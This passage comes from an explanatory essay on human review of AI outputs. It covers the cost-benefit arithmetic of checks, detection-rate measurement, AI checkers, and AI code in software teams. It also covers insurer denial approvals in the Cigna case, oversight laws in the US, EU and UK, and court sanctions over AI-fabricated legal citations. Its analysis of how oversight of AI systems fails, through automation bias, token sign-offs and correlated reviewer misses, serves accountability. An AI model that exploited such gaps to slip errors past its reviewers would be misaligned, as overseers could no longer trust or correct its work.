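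Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and gave them AI recommendations of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. However, the recruiters knew how good their AI was, while someone reviewing ordinary drafts has to guess.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with code in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed an automatic check, and two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the check but broke a requirement. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct solution came in between, they caught it in 1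 of 11 cases.

Alertness may therefore fade quickly once things go well. But the numbers are small, and participants caught silent defects about equally often before and after they had seen a visible failure (39% and 40%). Also, two thirds of the solutions were faulty, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when errors are rare.

### Comparing the cost of a check with the loss it prevents

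If false corrections are too rare to matter, a check is worth doing when:

p × d × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose a heating company uses a model to draft quotes for customers. About 2% of the drafts contain a pricing mistake, which costs the company €1,500 on average, and a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes. Each check saves an average of €18 (0.02 × 0.6 × €1,500). If a check takes ten minutes of an employee's time at €60 an hour, it costs €10 and is worth doing. If the company switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes, the saving falls to €9, which is less than the check costs.

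False corrections reduce the saving by the damage they do. If the reviewer also spoils 1% of the correct quotes, at €300 each, the original saving falls from €18 to about €15.

This rule's weakness is that a company seldom knows p or the loss. If the error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, checking a quote saves between €4.50 and €36, and the company can't tell from the rule whether to check. The average loss is often even harder to estimate because it may depend on one disaster that hasn't happened yet. A company may also leave out losses that fall on its customers.

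Adding checks whenever there is doubt has drawbacks too. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a detailed checking procedure for accountants in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, but accept that its costs may exceed its benefits.

Even with poor estimates, the rule helps a company decide what to check first. A quote for a €400 repair and one for a €90,000 installation may have similar error rates and take equally long to check, but a mistake in the second could cost far more. It therefore makes sense to rank outputs by how much damage an error could do and how hard it would be to undo. An internal note that anyone can correct later needs less checking than a bank payment that may be hard to reverse.

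It also helps to know which outputs are likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A likely reason is that the second system gave better signs of which answers to doubt. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference in how much review each system needed.

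### Measuring error and detection rates

A company can estimate p by fully verifying a random sample of outputs, including ones that look unimportant. If 300 outputs contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample that size would be error-free only about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free outputs, so sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters, though it is good at revealing common errors.

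Mistakes by the person or software checking the sample can distort the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) works through this problem for a language model that labels online posts. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and the checker recognises 80% of the errors but also flags 2% of the correct outputs. It will report an error rate of 2.78%, almost three times the true one. When errors are rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than misses do. If the checker's own error rates are known, the company can work back to the true figure:

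true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 1%. For a small sample, comparing every suspected error with the evidence is simpler.

To estimate d, the employer can plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so the employer should combine results over several months. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, since absurd mistakes are easier to catch and would make the estimate too high. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewers miss before the output takes effect.

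Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked enough. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

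Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Feedback, practice or both may explain the rise. An employer should therefore plant errors mainly to measure detection, without counting on them to make reviewers more alert.

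### Second reviewers

A second reviewer seems to offer a large improvement. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error 4% of the time (20% × 20%), so together they catch 96%.

But two people who read the same fluent draft will tend to miss the same things. A wrongly expanded abbreviation looks right to both, and neither can notice a missing test result without opening the record. In the extreme case, both reviewers catch the 80% of errors that are visible in the draft and miss the 20% that are visible only in the record, which neither opens. The pair then catches no more than one reviewer would alone. Most pairs probably fall somewhere between this case and fully independent checking. A reviewer may also relax because somebody else is checking, as discussed later.

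A second reviewer is more useful with different evidence or a different task from the first. For example, one reviewer can compare a draft letter with the prescription record while the other, who hasn't seen the draft, lists what the letter should contain. This makes them less likely to miss the same errors. If the second reviewer sees the first one's comments beforehand, the two judgements are no longer independent.

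Adding reviewers can also add errors, because each one may change outputs that were correct. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and each reviewer catches 80% of errors but wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs. With one reviewer, the error rate is about 1.2%. If the office adopts every change that either of two independent reviewers makes, the rate rises to about 2%, twice the rate without review. Reviewers can avoid this by checking the evidence when they disagree.

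### AI models as checkers

A second AI model is cheaper than a second person and doesn't get bored. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI checker is valuable because its mistakes differ from human ones. In its example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and both are wrong in only 6% of cases. That figure comes from multiplying their error rates (20% × 30%), which assumes that their errors are unrelated. This assumption is more plausible when the AI checks a person's work than when it checks another model's draft, since even models from different developers train on much of the same text.

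Detection rates vary widely across published tests of AI checkers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted in scientific papers. When it searched 60 published papers, people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, or 83%. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on manuscripts with 145 verified errors. The models caught 12% when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to verify the content. Current models probably do better, but the second study suggests that it is worth explicitly asking a model to verify the content.

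The share of a checker's flags that are right also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a checker catches 60% of errors and flags 1% of correct outputs. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, 87% of its flags will be right. If only 1% are wrong, 38% of the same checker's flags will be right, and people may begin to ignore them.

A flag also prevents harm only if somebody fixes the error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In its standard case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and people correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. When either rate was lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if people reviewed only what the AI had flagged, and 24 or 25 reached it if staff also did ordinary reviews of other cases.

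Some human checking therefore remains useful where the AI has found nothing. For *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a study of how programmers are changing their review practices, Treude and Baltes had one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI classify the same documents. The models agreed on 88% of 819 labels. Because both could make the same mistake, Treude also checked a random 15% (roughly 80) of the 550 labels on which the two models and an earlier AI-assisted attempt all agreed, and changed one. That result is encouraging, though someone who already knows the models' answer may be inclined to accept it.

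### What has happened in software

Software development has the most data on what happens when AI produces more work than people can review. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before merging it into the main program. According to Treude and Baltes, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

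Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers about two years of records from 22,000 developers. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Median time a pull request spends in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
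| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Incidents (such as outages) per pull request | +243% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |

These figures suggest that reviewers are overloaded, but they are correlations, and Faros AI sells tools for managing this problem. Larger changes naturally contain more bugs, and the company has not yet examined whether size explains the increase. The two incident figures are also hard to reconcile. Developers merged 16% more pull requests, so if staffing was steady, a 58% rise in monthly incidents would mean roughly 36% more incidents per pull request, not the reported 243%. The figures may come from different sets of companies. The monthly figure is probably the safer guide to the rise in incidents.

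Public projects show a different trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. This does not contradict Faros AI, which counted all pull requests inside companies, but it shows that more AI code need not mean less review.

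However, much of that review was not independent. In 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who reviewed the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with 22% for human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code appears to get either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Treude and Baltes add that some developers now review code in their conversation with the agent, which leaves no trace in the pull request, so some changes that look unreviewed may have been reviewed carefully.

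Faros AI argues that companies should improve code before it reaches reviewers instead of adding reviewers. The arithmetic gives this some support. If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faults, 2% of changes remain faulty. Halving the model's error rate or raising detection to 90% would each reduce this to 1%, but halving the error rate needs no extra reviewing time. Part of the gain will disappear, though, if reviewers become less attentive as faults become rarer.

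Some organisations have instead tightened approval, though the best-known case is disputed. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false, and Fortune (2026) reports its statement that such sign-off is not required. Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

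The evidence is stronger for a narrower measure. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing documents seen by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for critical systems. These accounts are compatible with Amazon's denial if the extra steps applied to critical systems whether or not anyone had used AI.

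Such a rule would fit the cost calculation better than one that singles out AI code. A fault that stops customers from paying costs the same whoever wrote the code, and senior engineers have too little time to approve every small change. A rule for AI-written code would also not have covered the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, because the AI had only given advice.

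## When an approval counts as a real review

A rule that a senior engineer or a doctor must approve something achieves little if that person approves it without looking. An approval is a real review if the reviewer would probably have refused the output had it been seriously wrong. Nobody can observe this directly, so courts, regulators and employers have to look at the conditions in which the reviewer worked. Five matter most:

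1. **Time** to examine the points on which the output could be wrong.
2. **Access to evidence** that could contradict the output.
3. **Competence** to understand that evidence.
4. **Authority to refuse** the output or change it.
5. **No penalty for refusing**, whether in pay, workload or job security.

### The Cigna denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer can deny it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

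Approval without review is an older problem than language models. The system behind the denials, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), was simple software that Cigna had used for more than a decade. It compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for them. If the diagnosis did not match, the software marked the claim for denial, and doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 took ten seconds.

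PxDx also made cheap claims worth denying. Cigna had paid many of them because an ordinary denial required a nurse and a doctor to look at the claim and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

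One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors use the test to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

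Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. A former executive, Ron Howrigon, disputed that PxDx was designed to speed up payment, since Cigna had already been paying these claims.

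Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna argued that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It said they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the scientific evidence. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

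In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), allowed three of the six patients to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to run their health plans as promised. It dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits, and removed the other three patients from the remaining claims because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx never handled their insurance claims. The plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna's reading would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which the court found to conflict with the plan's plain language. The court added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the software.

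At that stage a court has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. By August 2026 two named patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Both sides then proposed a new timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients would ask in late October for permission to represent everyone affected, and written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether the reviews were lawful is unlikely before 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

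### Hard cases for the five conditions

The time a reviewer needs depends on what they are certifying. Confirming that a diagnosis code is missing from a list might take two seconds, and checking a dose against a prescription on the same screen might take ten. But the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter certified that his test was medically unnecessary, and no doctor could establish that without reading about him.

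A reviewer can also have plenty of evidence but none that could reveal the error, and this gap is easy to miss. Suppose a loan officer receives a low credit score along with the applicant's payslips and bank statements. If the score is low because of somebody else's unpaid phone bill, the officer could spend an hour on the file without finding out.

A professional licence does not guarantee competence for a particular question, as the second refusal of van Terheyden's claim suggests. A workable standard is that the reviewer can recognise evidence against the output and knows when to ask for a test or a specialist. Competence cannot mean being more accurate than the system, because few generalist doctors could then review Microsoft's diagnostic system, which did much better than they did on simulated cases.

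A reviewer may have formal authority to reject a recommendation but little ability to do so in practice. A housing officer, for example, might be able to accept a recommendation with one click but need a written justification and a manager's agreement to reject it. The officer still has real authority if the manager usually agrees, though rejecting takes more work. If the manager almost never agrees, the manager is making the decision without having read the file.

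When reviewers are penalized after refusing to approve something, it is often for the time they took rather than for the refusal itself. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who decided whether to accept nurses' recommendations to deny care. Day read the records and found serious mistakes. In one case, a nurse had recommended denying a neck scan when the injury was to the hip. But Day was slower than most of her colleagues. The company's monthly spreadsheet allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment, and in 2020 her managers told her to raise her productivity score or risk being fired.

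Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said that it forbids doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation. It also denied that doctors' pay depended on how long they took over cases, though in a 2019 email Day's manager listed case volume among the factors in raises and bonuses. Cigna argued that working fast would favour approvals, because a denial takes more work. Day and another former Cigna doctor said that denying was quicker, because the nurses had already written the denial. Either way, people under time pressure will tend to choose the quicker answer, so employers should make accepting and refusing take about the same time.

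Meeting all five conditions makes a real review possible but doesn't prove that one took place. The hardest case to judge is a reviewer who meets them all and agrees with the system every time. If the system makes one error in 1,000 outputs, there is a 61% chance that a batch of 500 contains none, in which case a perfect reviewer would approve them all. If it makes errors in 5% of outputs, the batch should contain about 25, and approving all 500 would be alarming.

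### What American states require of insurers

California already required a licensed professional to make medical denials when the patients sued Cigna. The California Legislature added detail in *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

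The law forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds based even partly on medical necessity, but does not forbid it to approve care. Any tool an insurer uses must take account of the individual patient, may not rely solely on group data, and must be open to state inspection. These rules cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. They also cover reviews done after treatment, as Cigna's were.

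SB 1120 directly addresses competence and evidence, but it sets no minimum review time and does not protect doctors whose employers penalise slow work. An insurer that gave doctors four minutes per case could argue that it complied, and a regulator would have to show that four minutes was too short to review and consider the record.

Other states have followed, with wording that differs in important ways:

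| State | What the law requires or forbids |
|---|---|
| Nebraska | AI output may not be the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas | An automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona | A doctor must carry out an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment" |
| Maryland | An AI tool must take the patient's history and circumstances into account, and the state may audit it |

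The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises the Nebraska and Maryland rules, the American Medical Association summarises the Texas rule, and Arcand's *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials* (2025) summarises the Arizona rule. A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" is the easiest to satisfy with a token review, because an insurer can claim that the doctor's click was a second basis. Arizona's wording is harder to evade because it describes what the doctor must do.

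Seven more states passed laws in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. The laws take effect between June 2026 (Washington) and January 2028 (Illinois), according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Iowa's law focuses on competence. The insurer's review organisation must give the treating provider a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications, according to the National Law Review (2026). At the federal level, however, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to override most state regulation of AI, InsuranceNewsNet reports.

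### The European tests

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

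An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines revised in 2018, which require human oversight to be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines cover three of the five conditions, but not time or penalties.

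In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the protection to an earlier step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

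This test measures how much the decision depends on the score, not how carefully someone reviewed it. A loan officer who studies every file but still refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be drawing strongly on the score. The court did not specify how much reliance is too much. Its approach usefully prevents lenders from escaping the rule merely by adding a signature, but it may also catch careful reviewers who agree with an accurate score.

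The EU's AI Act deals with the design of the system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Its five paragraphs set out what human oversight must involve:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system's design, including its interface, must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse |
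| 3 | Oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider must build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both |
| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions |
| 4(b) | They must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias" |
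| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 4(d) | They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system |
| 4(e) | They must be able to stop the system safely |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control |

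The requirements in paragraph 4 apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act does not specify this.

Laws rarely name automation bias. Paragraph 4(b) does, but it requires only that people be able to remain aware of it. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, planted errors misled the physicians despite their AI training. A provider might comply with paragraph 4(b) by putting a warning on the screen and change very little. Paragraph 5 is stricter because it requires two separate checks, but two people comparing the same blurred images may make the same mistake.

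Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. As a result, there is no enforcement record yet to show how strictly regulators will interpret it.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts.

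The same Act relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions from February 2026. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The change may reduce the incentive to stage a human review, because a company can openly automate a decision and provide the safeguards instead. But a company that wants to avoid the safeguards still has a reason to describe a quick click as meaningful review.

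### Whether oversight rules ask the impossible

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules wrongly assume reviewers will notice and override an algorithm's bad advice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green compared what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. The research indicates that people often follow bad advice, reject good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart.

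Green also claims that these policies do harm because they make flawed systems acceptable. A government agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The agency then has less reason to fix or abandon the algorithm, and the official becomes a convenient person to blame. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would get to review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

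How well people review algorithmic output can depend on how the review is designed. For example, the data science students who had to write down their reasons rejected far more flawed suggestions than those who only clicked. This weakens the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it supports the demand for evidence, since an agency cannot know how well its own reviews work without measuring them.

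Human review can serve purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the people affected with dignity and slowing a process down. California, for instance, requires insurers to give a patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. Someone who can explain and reopen a decision is useful even if they seldom find mistakes on their own. But such a person does not help patients who never learn that they have grounds to complain.

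The Cigna case also suggests that a rule people often break can still give others a way to challenge the practice. The patients' plans promised that a doctor would decide, and a state law required it. Their surviving claims depend on that promise and that law, and without them the patients would have had much less to sue over. The challenge was slow, however, and began only after reporters obtained internal records.

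On balance, Green's criticism is strongest against rules that require only that a human be involved somewhere in the process, such as a ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. It is weaker against rules that specify what the reviewer must examine. It would lose most of its force against a rule that required proof of how many errors reviewers catch, but none of the laws described here clearly requires such proof.

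### Evidence that reviews are real

Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect, and it is better at exposing a false review than at confirming a real one. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Averages can also mislead. If a reviewer spends one second on each of 99 cases and ten minutes on the hundredth, the average is about seven seconds, even though almost every case got only one. An employer should look at the whole distribution, especially the share of cases that took less time than reading the evidence would.

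The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. A rate near zero may mean that the reviewers aren't paying attention or that the system makes very few errors. A higher rate is not necessarily better. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and two reviewers each override 40 outputs, a rate of 4%. One corrects all the wrong outputs and leaves no errors. The other misses every wrong output and introduces errors into 40 correct ones, leaving 80 errors. If an employer sets a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by changing trivial details, so somebody has to check whether a sample of the overrides was right.

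Successful appeals can reveal errors that reviewers missed, but only for people who appeal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. The committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for mostly older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all the refusals were wrong. It would also be a mistake to assume that denials nobody appealed were correct. If only 5% of patients appeal and 80% of them win, the insurer reverses 4% of its denials and can present the other 96% as correct, although nobody has rechecked most of them.

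Planted errors come closest to testing whether a reviewer would have refused a bad output. The results can still look too favourable if reviewers recognise the planted errors or know when a test is under way. Because reviewers earn credit for rejecting a planted error, the test may also miss the effect of penalties for rejecting real outputs, which may include a missed target or an argument with a manager. An employer should therefore also check whether reviewers who find real problems refuse the output.

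Together, these measures can help assess a reviewer who always agrees. Suppose the reviewer approved all 500 real outputs but caught 18 of 20 planted errors, which resembled the system's usual mistakes and arrived unannounced. If 5% of the real outputs had been wrong, the reviewer would have caught about 22 of them at that detection rate. Finding none suggests that the system made very few errors in that batch. If the reviewer had caught only 2 of the 20 planted errors, the 500 approvals would provide almost no evidence about the system's accuracy.

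## The case for holding the signer responsible

Few of the people who rely on an approval will ever learn how many planted errors the reviewer caught. Courts and professional bodies mostly apply a simpler rule, under which the person who signs an output is responsible for it. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. A signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable check.
2. The signer was free to make that check or to withhold approval.
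3. Other people rely on the signature because somebody answers for it.

If all three are true, a signer who skipped the check is responsible for the errors it would have caught, whether the text came from a junior colleague or a language model. The argument does not cover errors that a reasonable check would have missed, and other people may also be at fault.

Courts began applying this reasoning to AI with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and another had signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. Judge Castel sanctioned both under Rule 11 of the US federal courts. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. Castel reasoned that the fake opinions cited in the brief were not existing law. The court did not need a new rule about AI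 because Rule 11, which is decades older than chatbots, already applied.

### Leiske v. Kidd

The Delaware lawyer mentioned earlier, who corrected false quotations by deleting the quotation marks, was Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger, one of the state's most prominent firms. Rollo's clients were in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, described what happened in a letter dated 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

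Rollo signed and filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the other side told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, Rollo acknowledged that an AI tool had revised the text and that nobody had properly verified the citations, which he attributed to an oversight in a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief.

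The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. The decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not discuss that idea. Deleting the quotation marks arguably made the error harder to find, because a reader can search a judgment for an exact quotation but has to read the judgment to reject a paraphrase.

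When the other side pointed out the citation errors, Rollo complained that they should have discussed them with him before going to the court, and insisted that the cited cases supported his arguments. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

Will wrote that using AI to prepare a filing is "not inherently problematic" if the lawyer carefully verifies the output. But the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is "nondelegable", and a lawyer cannot meet it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". Will ordered Rollo to explain under oath who had entered the prompts, how the citation check had worked, and whether he had read the judgments before filing the correction.

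In a second letter, on 13 November, Will ordered Rollo to pay the court $2,500 of his own money. As Brinsa recounts, Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Will did not send Rollo to an AI ethics course, because Rollo had already completed several and led the firm's own training.

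Rollo was fined because he signed without making sure that the citation check was adequate. He had to pay even though he knew a great deal about AI, he had arranged for two other people to check the citations, and his clients won the fee dispute.

### What a signature certifies

In many offices, a signature means less than "I checked this". A senior partner who signs forty documents a week is often vouching for the people who prepared them. On this view, it is unfair to hold the partner to a promise of personal checking that nobody in the office thought the partner was making.

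For court filings, the court's rules determine what a signature means, whatever colleagues understand among themselves. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1991 that a signature certifies that the signer has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Judge Julie Robinson of the US District Court for the District of Kansas quotes this passage in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the most detailed ruling so far on how to divide responsibility among several signers.

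Five lawyers had signed two briefs in a patent case. One of them had used ChatGPT, and at one point had asked it to write the order a judge would write to reject the other side's motion. Robinson listed eleven problems with the citations in the main brief, including a case that did not exist and several invented quotations. All five lawyers said they had acted in good faith. Robinson replied that Rule 11 asks what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest mistake can still break it. All five had broken the rule and received a public admonishment, but the further penalties varied:

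| Signer | Conduct | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel who drafted the main brief | Used ChatGPT twice, verified nothing and told none of the others | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in that court, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities and set up checking procedures |
| Lead attorney | Did not look at either brief | $3,000 fine and an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
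| Senior counsel | Did not look at either brief and was on holiday abroad | $3,000 fine |
| Local counsel | Received both briefs on the day they were due and read them, but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior associate | Made small edits, as instructed | None |

A harder objection is that trusting a competent colleague can itself be a reasonable check. If every signer had to repeat all the work, delegating it would save no time. But if each signer is allowed to rely on another, the work can easily go unchecked. The Kansas local counsel relied on the lawyers who had drafted the briefs. In a ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a lawyer with almost 40 years of experience made the opposite excuse, saying he mainly did business work and relied on local counsel to manage court filings. The judge found this unpersuasive.

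The English High Court took a similar view in its 2025 judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*. It said that the duty to check AI research falls both on lawyers who use AI and on those who rely on others' use of it, and compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. Lawyers may therefore delegate the checking, but they are still responsible for whether it is done properly.

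None of these rulings specifies how much a signer must recheck after a competent person has already checked. Robinson condemned "blind reliance" on another lawyer, which suggests that some informed reliance is acceptable. A sensible minimum would be to look at the checker's record of sources opened and to read the sources on which the main argument depends. Judges also disagree about how far responsibility spreads. In an order from the highest local court of the District of Columbia, the majority wrote that every attorney at the firm who signed a brief "bears some responsibility" for its invented cases. ComplexDiscovery reports that one judge on the panel argued at length in the same order for a narrower reading of that line.

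### How free signers are

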